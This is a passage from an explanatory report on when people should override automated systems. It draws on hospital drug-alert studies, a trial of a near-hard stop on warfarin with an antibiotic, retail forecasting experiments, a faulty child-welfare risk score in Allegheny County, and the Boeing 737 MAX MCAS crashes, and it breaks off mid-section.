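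A high override rate may reflect careless doctors or poor alerts, and finding out which requires a review of individual cases. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* reports such a review at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Over three years, staff overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug combinations and duplicate drugs, and about 60% of the overrides were appropriate.

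For every 100 alerts, then, staff accepted about 27, rightly overrode 44 and wrongly overrode 29. If all the accepted alerts were correct, a change was needed in 56 of the 100 cases and staff made it in 27. For errors that triggered an alert, h, the share of errors that people catch in the designer's formula from the first section, would be just under half. Many alerts were unnecessary, and staff also dismissed many that mattered.

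In the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review for the US government, attributes much of this variation to the type of alert. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) reports that pharmacists at a German hospital found most alerts correct in content but many irrelevant to the particular patient. A warning to monitor kidney function, for example, is of little help to a doctor who has already ordered the test.

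Doctors can be much more receptive to specific warnings. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined alerts for patients whose genes make them break down certain painkillers slowly. Clinicians overrode 882 of the 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The rate differed by setting, at 14% for inpatients and 52% in family and internal medicine.

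Drug alerts seem to help on balance, even though doctors override most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 69 studies and found that nearly all reported better prescribing. The minority of alerts that doctors accept can be enough to produce a benefit. However, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) points out that unnecessary alerts can make overriding a habit, which carries over to the important ones. A hospital might therefore be tempted to remove the override for the few drug combinations that matter most.

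### A nearly hard stop for two drugs

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this idea in a randomised trial published in 2010. They chose warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom considered this one of very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter, according to Penn Medicine, the university's hospital group. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians kept prescribing them.

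The trial was due to run for seven months from August 2006. It included 1,872 doctors in training and 99 nurse practitioners (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*). The researchers randomly assigned 985 of them to a new block, while the other 986 continued to get phone calls from the pharmacists.

A hard stop is a block that the user cannot override from the screen where it appears. Strom's team called theirs "nearly" hard because it had one exception on the screen. When a clinician tried to order the second drug, a window appeared that described the combination as completely prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. The instructions depended on which drug came second:

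- If the patient was already taking the antibiotic, the clinician should discontinue it, and the order for warfarin would then go through.
- If the clinician was ordering the antibiotic and considered it urgent, they should contact the pharmacy to find out how to proceed.

The exception was for preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weakened immune systems. A clinician who entered this reason for the antibiotic could continue without a call.

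The block appeared 194 times. In the other group, the software silently recorded 148 occasions when it would have appeared. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the second drug within ten minutes. This happened in 57% of cases with the block and 13.5% without it.

Clinicians with the block reordered the drug in about 43% of cases, roughly half the 86.5% among clinicians without it. Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians with the block were 88% less likely to reorder the drug, but that figure is the reduction in the odds. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the groups still differed at the end.

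The measure may have counted some safe responses as failures of the block. Some clinicians may have stopped the antibiotic, following the instructions in the window, and then re-entered the warfarin order within ten minutes, so that the patient received only warfarin.

### Why the trial ended early

Each month, the researchers checked whether the block had delayed treatment that patients needed. They found four cases:

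- One patient received the antibiotic three days late.
- A critically ill patient did not receive the antibiotic as a preventive treatment.
- One patient received warfarin a day late.
- Another received warfarin three days late.

The researchers found no sign in the medical records that the delays had caused an infection or a clot, but the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial after about six months. The board had at first been so sure the block would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

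Whether the block did more good than harm remains unclear. The 194 alerts involved only 52 patients, and the block delayed treatment for four of them. Even if it protected all the others, it protected only 12 patients for each one whose treatment it delayed. That could be worthwhile if the combination often causes serious bleeding, but not if a missed dose of warfarin is likely to lead to a stroke. The trial was designed to measure prescribing, and Strom and Schinnar say that comparing the harms would require reviewing the records of patients who went on to receive both drugs. With so few patients, the true share whose treatment would be delayed could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

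### What the designers had and had not foreseen

The designers provided the pharmacy route and the pneumonia exception because they foresaw that some patients would urgently need the antibiotic. They also foresaw the two kinds of harm that later occurred, and decided before the trial began to monitor for late antibiotics and interruptions to warfarin. Without this monitoring, the four delays might have gone unnoticed, because there is little evidence when a patient does not receive a drug.

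They did not foresee that these routes would fail to prevent the delays. The window showed a way to proceed only to clinicians who needed to order the antibiotic. If a clinician tried to start warfarin for a patient already taking the antibiotic, the window displayed an instruction to discontinue the antibiotic. The clinician could still phone a pharmacist, but the message did not mention this option for patients who needed both drugs. Two of the four delays involved warfarin.

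The pneumonia exception had its own rule, but clinicians used it for only seven alerts. The critically ill patient who went without preventive treatment may have been eligible for it. If so, the clinician must have missed the exception or given up before using it. A rule for an anticipated exception helps only if people recognise that it applies to their case.

The trial's main measure counted any failure to reorder the drug within ten minutes as the desired response. It could not distinguish clinicians who had changed their minds from those who had given up, so cases in which a patient needed the drug and did not get it could have raised the block's apparent success rate. Any organisation that judges a block by how many actions it stops will have the same problem.

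After the trial, the hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call whenever a clinician ordered both drugs. About 300 patients a year still received the combination, according to Penn Medicine, sometimes for a good reason such as HIV. The call changed prescribing less than the block did, but busy doctors no longer had to find a pharmacist before treatment could start. The pharmacist contacted them instead, much as Toyota's team leader comes to the worker who pulls the cord.

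### Asking for a reason

A hospital can let doctors dismiss a prescription warning, require them to give a reason for overriding it, or block the prescription with no option to override. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared all three approaches at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. In 2024, the hospital's software flagged 123,914 prescriptions as questionable and handled each at one of three levels.

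| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
| Warning | Change the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | Change the prescription | 3,427 | 97% |

Asking for a reason appears to stop many more prescriptions than a reminder does, but the alert levels covered different problems. Most alerts about whether a drug suited the diagnosis were reminders, while most alerts about dose were warnings. Doctors may simply be more willing to correct a dose than to reconsider a diagnosis. A fair test would randomly assign the same type of problem to different alert levels.

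One error also accounts for much of the success. The hospital's prescribing software gave the default dose of a nasal spray as two sprays, meaning two per nostril, the adult dose. The checking software treated this as two in total, the correct dose for a child, so children could receive twice the recommended dose without any alert. After pharmacists corrected the rule in April, flagged prescriptions rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May.

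Doctors responding to these alerts stopped 15,113 prescriptions, 37% of the 40,877 stopped that year. Many of the alerts thus corrected a mistake that the prescribing software had introduced. Changing the default for children would have been better than asking doctors to fix the same dose thousands of times. Strong and Miller recommend eliminating this kind of exception.

A required reason can also let a second person judge the override. In Shanghai, the software sent the prescription and the doctor's reason to a pharmacist if one was online. If the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds, the prescription went ahead. Doctors gave reasons for 25,844 prescriptions, but pharmacists responded in time to only 1,089, or about one in 24. They approved 868 of these (80%). Doctors accepted 160 of the pharmacists' objections and rejected 60.

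If nobody reads the reasons, people have little cause to write useful ones. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that one of the most common reasons was "Will monitor", which does not show whether anyone monitored the patient. By contrast, nurses in Koppel and colleagues' study reported dead batteries, a problem the hospital could fix, and one hospital group replaced the batteries in all its machines.

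### When to close the override

Tang and colleagues recommend a mandatory block for drugs that a patient must not take, a required reason for most dose problems, and a reminder for low-risk matters. This is a sensible starting point, but the Philadelphia combination would have seemed to belong in the first group. The window described it as completely prohibited, but some patients needed both drugs.

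A complete block is easier to justify when no patient could need the order, as with a dose ten times higher than anyone can survive. For most other dangerous orders, the hospital must also consider how long a patient can wait. A block that requires a call to a pharmacist may delay treatment only slightly if one can be reached within minutes at any hour. If the call may go unanswered overnight, the doctor should be able to proceed after giving a reason, and a pharmacist should review the order as soon as possible.

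## When overrides improve decisions: retail ordering and child-welfare screening

Letting people override a system is worthwhile only if they can tell, at least partly, when it is wrong. In the hospital studies, reviewers judged overrides of drug alerts by reading patients' records afterwards. A company with less at stake can test its employees' judgement more directly by randomly carrying out some of their overrides, ignoring others and comparing the results, as an American seller of car parts did for a year.

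### A retailer that ignored some of its buyers' overrides

The retailer's software predicted demand for each part in each shop from vehicle registrations, the weather and the part's sales history, and flagged poor sellers for removal. The buyers who decided what the shops stocked could override the software and keep a flagged part. They did so more than half the time, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested whether the buyers were right in a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, reported in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*. The retailer followed the overrides in some shops and removed the parts anyway in a random selection of others.

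The buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. That figure includes both the bad removals they prevented and the good ones they blocked, so it already accounts for the fact that overriding can be worthwhile even when the software is probably right. Overrides raised profitability by more than 23% on parts that were new to the market, but lost money on mature or declining parts, which made up most of the range. In a pilot at the fashion chain Zara, managers who followed a tool's recommendations for clearance prices raised clearance revenue by almost 6%, IESE Insight reports.

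Kesavan and Kushwaha think the buyers had information about new parts that was unavailable to the software. While a car is under warranty, dealers supply its replacement parts, so an independent retailer has few sales to learn from. The manufacturers that supply the dealers see early demand, and interviews showed that buyers often talked to these manufacturers. The profit figures fit this explanation but do not prove it. A rule that protected every new part from removal might have produced some of the same gain without private information or work by the buyers.

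Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole examined individual stocking decisions at a car-parts retailer. In *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, published in FM magazine, they report that managers overrode 48% of the software's recommendations in one product category. The researchers classed 38% of all decisions as probably unwarranted overrides and about 10% as missed chances to correct the software. In the remaining decisions, managers rightly overrode the software (about 10%) or rightly accepted its recommendation (43%). The managers therefore corrected about half of the software's errors but also overrode nearly half of its sound recommendations (38 out of every 81), which is about what they would have achieved by choosing overrides at random.

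Despite this average, the managers' judgement improved decisions about new parts and parts with volatile demand. It made decisions worse for shops with independent owners, who were more reluctant to tie up cash in stock. Managers went below the software's recommendation in 7% of their overrides for company-owned shops and 37% of those for independent shops. Choi and colleagues count many of these reductions as mistakes because the part would probably have sold, but an owner who was short of cash might still have preferred to hold less stock.

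### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

A later experiment had the opposite result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) studied a spare-parts chain where buyers could change the demand forecast used by the stocking software. The buyers' changes raised profits by an average of 4.92% compared with leaving the forecast unchanged.

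In Herrmann's scheme, the buyers in the 2020 experiment changed a single outcome (level 2), while these buyers changed data that the software used (level 3). Changing the data may work better because people contribute what they know about demand and leave the rest of the calculation to the software. But the experiments also differed in their tools and decisions, so they don't establish that it does.

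Nearly all of the gain came from the products that had earned the most gross margin in the previous year. In Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix, the top tenth of products by this measure accounted for about two-thirds of the gain, and the top fifth for 97%. In three of the lower tenths, the software earned more without the buyers. By the same calculation, reviewing only the top 30% of products would have produced about 7% more gain than reviewing them all. Yet among established products, the buyers changed the forecast for 79% of those with low margins, almost the same share as for those with high margins (82%).

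The appendix also shows why useful information does not guarantee a useful adjustment. Let ε be the error in the software's forecast and η the person's adjustment. The error that remains is ε + η, and its variance, a measure of how widely the errors scatter, is

Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2·Cov(ε, η)

The adjustment adds scatter of its own, Var(η), because people also react to things that don't matter. It reduces the total only if it goes against the software's error strongly enough, which means

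Cov(ε, η) < −½·Var(η)

In the experiment, Var(η) was about 2,361 and the covariance about −2,065, so the variance of the errors fell by roughly 1,770. If the buyers had changed the forecasts by as much but the covariance had been only half as strong, about −1,032, the variance of the errors would have risen by almost 300. Their adjustments would have made the forecasts worse even though they still knew something that the software did not.

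Kesavan and colleagues also found that better forecasts do not necessarily bring higher profits. Most research on adjusted forecasts measures only accuracy, so it gives less direct evidence about whether the adjustments benefit a company.

### Upward and downward adjustments to sales forecasts

The best-known study of this kind, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), compared more than 60,000 forecasts with actual sales at four companies. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes the companies as a drug company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. Software produced the first forecast, and staff could adjust it for things like a coming sales promotion. On average, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate at the three manufacturers but not at the retailer.

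Staff at the food company adjusted 91% of their forecasts. Many adjustments across the companies were tiny, and Fildes and Goodwin suspected that people sometimes made them just to show they were doing their job. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings changed more of the forecasts they discussed early, before they got tired.

On average, lowering a forecast made it more accurate, while raising it made it less accurate. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper on the same companies, reports the manufacturers' average errors as a percentage of actual sales. Downward adjustments cut the error from 46.9% to 26.6%, while upward adjustments raised it from 29.1% to 39.6%. Across all 7,405 adjustments, the average error fell by 3.6 percentage points. If the companies had allowed only the downward adjustments,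 it would have fallen by about 9 points across the same forecasts.

A minority of large errors caused most of the loss in accuracy, since the median error fell slightly after upward adjustments, from 20.2% to 17.6%. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encouraged when planning a promotion.

The working paper also reports how often staff adjusted in the right direction. An adjustment counts as large if its percentage change was above the median for adjustments in the same direction at the same company.

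| Adjustment | Right direction, manufacturers | Right direction, retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Small, upward | 55% | 36% |
| Large, upward | 74% | 61% |
| Small, downward | 63% | 77% |
| Large, downward | 79% | 82% |

An adjustment in the right direction can still go too far. If the software predicts sales of 500, staff raise the forecast to 560 and the company sells 520, the error doubles from 20 to 40. At the manufacturers, about a third of upward adjustments overshot actual sales and another third went in the wrong direction.

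The retailer's results looked far worse, because upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin found that its forecasters were often estimating how much stock would be enough in all but the most extreme weeks, rather than the most likely sales, and also called this a forecast. Their adjustments may have been better than they looked, but nobody at the company had checked whether the adjustments led to too much stock.

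The forecasts date from 2003 to 2005, and the software used simple methods such as exponential smoothing, a running average that gives recent sales more weight. At the retailer, the software's forecasts were less accurate than assuming that sales would stay at their latest level. Some of the staff's successful adjustments may therefore have corrected weaknesses that newer software does not have.

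### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

Staff at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that used administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. The score reflected the chance that a child would later be placed outside the home or be the subject of another call. If the score for placement outside the home reached 18, the software labelled an investigation mandatory. A call worker could still decide against one with a supervisor's approval.

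The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zero when they should have found earlier records, so staff had seen wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Most matched or came close, but some were far off. The fault allowed a test that researchers could not ethically have set up, since it required showing staff wrong scores.

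Suppose two calls both show a score of 12. The score is correct for one family, but it should have been 17 for the other because the software missed several earlier calls. Staff who relied only on the displayed score would investigate both kinds of call equally often.

Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, call workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. When social workers visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and 15% of the others. The social workers' decisions were also human judgements, so they don't prove harm, but they support the call workers' choices.

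Staff also followed mandatory labels less often when the labels were wrong. They sent 57% of wrongly labelled calls for investigation, compared with 66% of all calls with the label, so the rate for correctly labelled calls was above 66%. Staff still followed most of the wrong labels, but the 57% is not an error rate, because some of those families may have needed an investigation anyway.

Scores that were too high made a clear difference only in the top range. The fault may partly explain why staff were better at spotting scores that were too low. A worker who opened the county's records could see an earlier call that the software had missed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this separate access was a main reason staff could correct the scores. Call workers had also learned to read the records before the software existed. People hired later might lack this skill, which is the problem Bainbridge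 expected in the second generation of plant operators.

The test is weaker than a randomised experiment because the fault did not affect calls at random. It could hide records only for families who had some. The recalculated scores also sometimes used later information, such as a change in the suspected perpetrator. If that information came from an investigation, the investigation could have raised the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues considered such changes less important than the faulty queries. In a follow-up based on the same fault, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova call decisions that depart from a wrong score "corrective overrides".

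Newer trials have randomised access to risk scores. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial with a sample of 4,681 in which some child-protection workers had an algorithm to help them decide what to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and the agency placed fewer Black children under surveillance. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo) covers 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a score provided foster care or services to more of the highest-risk children, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment.

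Both trials compared staff who had a score with staff who did not, and staff made the final decision in either case. The results are good evidence for adding software to human judgement, but they do not show whether staff improved on the score when they departed from it. The Allegheny fault helps to show this.

### Giving people a little control

A good algorithm can help only if people use it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, which can lead them to reject the algorithm even after seeing it do better.

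A second paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), tested whether giving people some control over the forecasts would help. Participants predicted high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test and earned more if they were accurate. They could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

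In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, and 76% chose it when they could move each prediction by up to ten percentiles. In another experiment, with 816 people, the size of the permitted change hardly mattered. The share who chose the model was 71% when people could change its predictions by up to ten percentiles, 71% when the limit was five and 68% when it was two, compared with 47% when they could change nothing. In a third experiment, people who had been free to adjust the model were more satisfied and more likely to choose it again.

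People who could adjust the predictions also made smaller errors, but this was because more of them used the model. Their adjustments need not have improved it. Suppose, with invented errors, that people are off by 25 percentiles on their own and that adjusting worsens the model's error from 17.5 to 18.5. With the shares from the first experiment, the average errors are

- without adjustment: 0.32 × 17.5 + 0.68 × 25 = 22.6
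- with adjustment: 0.76 × 18.5 + 0.24 × 25 = 20.1

The group does better even though its adjustments make the model less accurate. If everyone had to use the model unchanged, the average error would be only 17.5. An employer who can require staff to use a reliable model therefore has less reason to let them adjust it as an incentive.

In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi found a similar effect on acceptance at a drinks vending-machine business. Workers were reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice but became more willing once the algorithm took their forecasts into account.

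Greater acceptance of a tool is harmful if the tool is worse than the people using it. Enough control to make people accept a tool may also be far too little to correct a serious error. Some scores in Allegheny County were more than 12 points too low. Staff allowed to change a score by two points might have felt more in control, but they could not have brought those scores close to the right values.

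### Private information, large errors and feedback

The retail experiments suggest that people should override a system when they have information the system lacks, but the wider evidence on forecasting is less encouraging. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically reduced bias and error for just over half of the products. There was little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

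These findings are compatible, because private information varies in quality. A parts buyer who asks a manufacturer about early orders learns something about demand. A planner who listens to a marketing team's hopes for its own promotion also gets information the software lacks, but those hopes may be a poor guide to sales. The hotline staff could look up records that the software had misread, so they did not need a private source. Overrides seem to improve decisions when people have reliable evidence that does not come through the system itself.

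Removing people's discretion can also lose what they know. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, ran an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which either a manager or an algorithm drew up each analyst's list of cases. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm. The algorithm replaced the managers' choices altogether, so the experiment does not show how well managers would have overridden its lists.

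A person may also have reason to step in when their own estimate is far from the system's output. Large adjustments were more often in the right direction at all four companies, and hotline staff investigated high-risk families about as often when the displayed score was far too low. But making an adjustment larger does not make it better. By the formula from the spare-parts experiment, adjustments that vary half as much as the software's errors reduce the scatter only if their correlation with those errors is below −0.25. If they vary as much as the errors, the correlation must be below −0.5.

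Fildes and Goodwin's explanation is that a large change takes nerve, so people make one mainly when they have a good reason. If a company banned small adjustments, staff might enlarge them to get around the ban. In the working paper, forecasts also tended to be more biased after larger adjustments, so even well-informed people may adjust too much. Asking for specific evidence seems safer than setting a minimum size.

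Feedback has a mixed record as a remedy for poor overrides. Seeing an algorithm make errors can make people reluctant to use it, even when it performs better than they do. People may also keep making poor overrides after seeing their own errors. Fildes and colleagues' working paper cites a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept making adjustments even though a display showed that these reduced accuracy and cost them money.

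Organisations may be able to learn more from the results than individuals do. Fildes and Goodwin recommend recording a reason for every adjustment and reviewing large errors without blame. In their survey, 69% of companies said they recorded reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. With such records, a company could find out which kinds of override help and limit the rest. It could also correct a consistent bias afterwards, as Fildes and colleagues did in the pooled data, where a statistical correction improved the adjusted forecasts.

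However, some outcomes are never recorded. When a buyer accepts a removal, nobody learns how many of the parts the shop would have sold. When a call worker decides against an investigation, no social worker visits to see whether the child was safe. A retailer can collect some of the missing sales data by keeping a few randomly chosen flagged parts in stock. A child-welfare agency cannot risk children's safety this way, but it can check whether children whose cases it did not investigate are later treated in hospital.

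## The Boeing 737 MAX: a design that relied on pilots' response

Airline pilots may have only seconds to correct an automated system, whereas hotline staff in Allegheny County had time to look up a family's records before departing from a score. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Java in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. Both were Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and on both a flight-control function called MCAS, acting on faulty sensor data, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Pilots had several ways to stop MCAS, and Boeing had judged an MCAS failure tolerable because it assumed pilots would use them promptly and correctly.

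### What MCAS did

A pilot raises the nose by pulling back the control column, which moves hinged surfaces on the tail called elevators. The larger surface in front of them, the stabiliser, can also tilt. Pilots adjust its angle, normally with electric switches on the control wheel, to "trim" the aircraft so that it keeps its attitude without anyone pulling or pushing the column. If the stabiliser is far from the right setting, they have to pull or push hard on the column.

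The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found that the engines and their casings tended to push the nose up further when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The company added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to tilt the stabiliser and bring the nose down. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the original version of MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand, the wing flaps were fully retracted and one sensor showed a high angle of attack.

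MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27° a second and by up to 2.5° at low speeds, so a full activation took about nine seconds. Pilots could stop or reverse it with the electric trim switches, but if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS acted again. This made sense if the angle really was too high, but a broken sensor kept showing a high angle whatever the aircraft did, so MCAS acted again five seconds after each correction.

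### The response Boeing counted on

Boeing expected pilots to deal with an unwanted activation in up to four steps:

1. Pull the column to hold the nose up.
2. Trim with the electric switches until the column needs no force.
3. If the stabiliser keeps moving by itself, recognise a "runaway stabiliser", disengage the autopilot and the autothrottle (which controls engine power), and set two cut-out switches that disconnect the electric trim motor.
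4. Trim by hand from then on, by turning a wheel next to the pilots' seats.

The third step, using the cut-out switches, stops MCAS but also disables the electric switches that pilots use to correct what MCAS has done.

According to ThePrint, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the failure within one second and react within three more. This probably explains why some accounts give the assumed response time as three seconds and others as four.

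The assumption affected the design through a functional hazard assessment, in which a manufacturer rates how serious each possible failure would be. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", meaning that it might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. The rating determined how much protection the equipment, procedures and training had to provide. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would not respond in time, it would have had to rate the failure as more serious and would have struggled to justify a design in which one broken sensor could cause it.

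Response time matters because the stabiliser keeps moving until somebody stops it. Boeing's engineers considered three seconds of movement, or 0.81°, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). A pilot who takes four seconds to respond must correct about 1.1°, and one who takes more than nine must correct the full 2.5°.

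Boeing had evidence that pilots could respond more slowly than it assumed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". CBS News dates the test to 2012. One pilot's reaction does not show how most pilots would respond, but it was a good reason to test more of them. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, about the result. The FAA was also delegating more of the certification work to Boeing, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the committee's *Final Committee Report*.

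Boeing also assumed that repeated activations would be no worse than one. *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster*, a 2019 article by Satcom Guru, quotes an international review that traced this assumption to the belief that pilots would fully re-trim the aircraft after each activation. If they did not, the next activation would start with the aircraft still partly out of trim.

In simulator tests, Boeing made the stabiliser move as MCAS would, but did not simulate a broken sensor, which also sets off several false warnings. The pilots therefore had only one problem to diagnose. Accounts differ on how thoroughly Boeing tested MCAS after extending it to lower speeds in 2016. The NTSB reports that pilots evaluated the change in a simulator and that Boeing kept the "major" rating. Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had not tested the full 2.5° of stabiliser movement or repeated activations,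 according to AirlineRatings.

### Two Lion Air crews with the same fault

The day before the Lion Air crash, engineers in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor with one that read 21° too high. The *Final Report* by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes the next flight, to Jakarta. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the wing is about to lose lift, ran for the whole flight. Other warnings showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

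The crew countered several MCAS activations with electric trim before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cut-out switches to turn off the trim motor, turned it back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again. The crew then trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight to Jakarta. They took three minutes and 40 seconds to stop MCAS, according to ThePrint, or 55 times the four seconds Boeing had assumed.

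The flight crew manual and training did not mention MCAS, so these pilots worked out a response to a function they did not know existed. After landing, they reported some of the warnings but not the stick shaker or their use of the cut-out switches, so the next crew had no record of the intervention that had worked. A system that documented interventions, as Herrmann requires, would have helped here.

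Lion Air 610 took off the next morning, at about 06:20 local time. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted. Over the next two minutes, before MCAS had acted, the first officer pointed out that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and asked air traffic control how high the aircraft was. The captain told him to carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not respond. The two pilots were also discussing where to fly and answering the controller's questions.

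At 06:22:33 the flaps were fully up, and MCAS moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units in about ten seconds. One unit is one degree, and a lower setting pushes the nose further down. The electric trim first moved the stabiliser back about 11 seconds after the flaps came up. It ran for five seconds and reached 4.7 units, undoing less than half of the change. AirInsight quotes KNKT's finding that the crew responded to the growing force on the column rather than to MCAS. KNKT considered the delay understandable because the crew had first used the column to hold the nose up.

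After a second activation, the crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS because it worked only with the flaps up. They then retracted the flaps, and MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time but did not fully undo the last few activations, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

The Lion Air pilots had started the checklist for disagreeing airspeeds but never identified a runaway stabiliser. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a runaway from continuous movement, but MCAS moved the stabiliser for about ten seconds, stopped, and started again after the pilots had trimmed. Each of the pilots' corrections appeared to work, which may have made the problem harder to recognise. A warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed might have helped, but a software error had disabled it on aircraft without an optional feature that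 Lion Air had not bought.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The change added a description of how a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down trimming, and an instruction to follow the existing runaway procedure and leave the cut-out switches set for the rest of the flight. Ethiopian Airlines distributed the information to its pilots through a document system. The French accident investigators, BEA, later criticised the airline for relying on a system that could not show whether pilots had read and understood the information.

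On 10 March 2019 the left sensor failed just after take-off. It read 74.5°, about 59° more than the right one, and set off the captain's stick shaker. The captain engaged the autopilot on the third attempt and asked for the flaps to be retracted. The autopilot disconnected after 32 seconds, and MCAS activated four seconds later. The table is based on the flight history in Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

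| Time after MCAS first acted | What happened | Stabiliser, in units | Anticipated action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | MCAS trims nose-down for nine seconds while the captain pulls the column | 4.6 to 2.1 | React within four seconds |
| 14 s | The captain trims nose-up for two seconds | 2.1 to 2.3 | Trim until the column needs no force |
| 22 s | MCAS acts again | 2.3 to 0.4 | Start from a trimmed aircraft |
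| 28 s | The captain trims for nine seconds, which also stops MCAS | 0.4 to 2.3 | Trim until the column needs no force |
| 38 s | The crew set the cut-out switches | 2.3 | The same |
| 1 min 54 s | The first officer tries the wheel and says it is not working | 2.3 | Trim by hand |
| 3 min 11 s | With the motor back on, the captain makes two short trim inputs | 2.3 | Leave the motor off |
| 3 min 21 s | MCAS acts for five seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 | None, since the motor should be off |

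The recording ended 23 seconds after the last activation began, with the aircraft diving at about 500 knots.

This crew used the cut-out switches after 38 seconds, nearly six times as fast as the Lion Air crew that landed safely. But they cut off the motor when the stabiliser was still about 2.5 units from where it needed to be. The captain's longer trim input had regained 1.9 units in nine seconds. At that rate, he could have corrected the rest in about 12 more seconds, and MCAS could not have acted while he held the switch. The runaway procedure, however, went directly from disengaging the automatic systems to the cut-out switches. The FAA's revised text mentioned that pilots could first use electric trim to relieve the column forces, but did not require this.

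The aircraft was also accelerating. The autothrottle stayed on and left the engines close to take-off power because data from the broken sensor had disrupted the usual reduction. The display still showed the autothrottle's normal standby mode, with no explicit alert. The runaway procedure included disengaging the autothrottle, but the crew left it on. About 40 seconds after they had set the cut-out switches, the aircraft passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots.

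### Could the pilots have turned the wheel?

Investigators tested the wheel in a training simulator in Addis Ababa, as described in Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim report* (2020). Raising the trim by one unit took about 15 turns. With the stabiliser at 2.5 units, close to its position when the first officer tried the wheel, they found:

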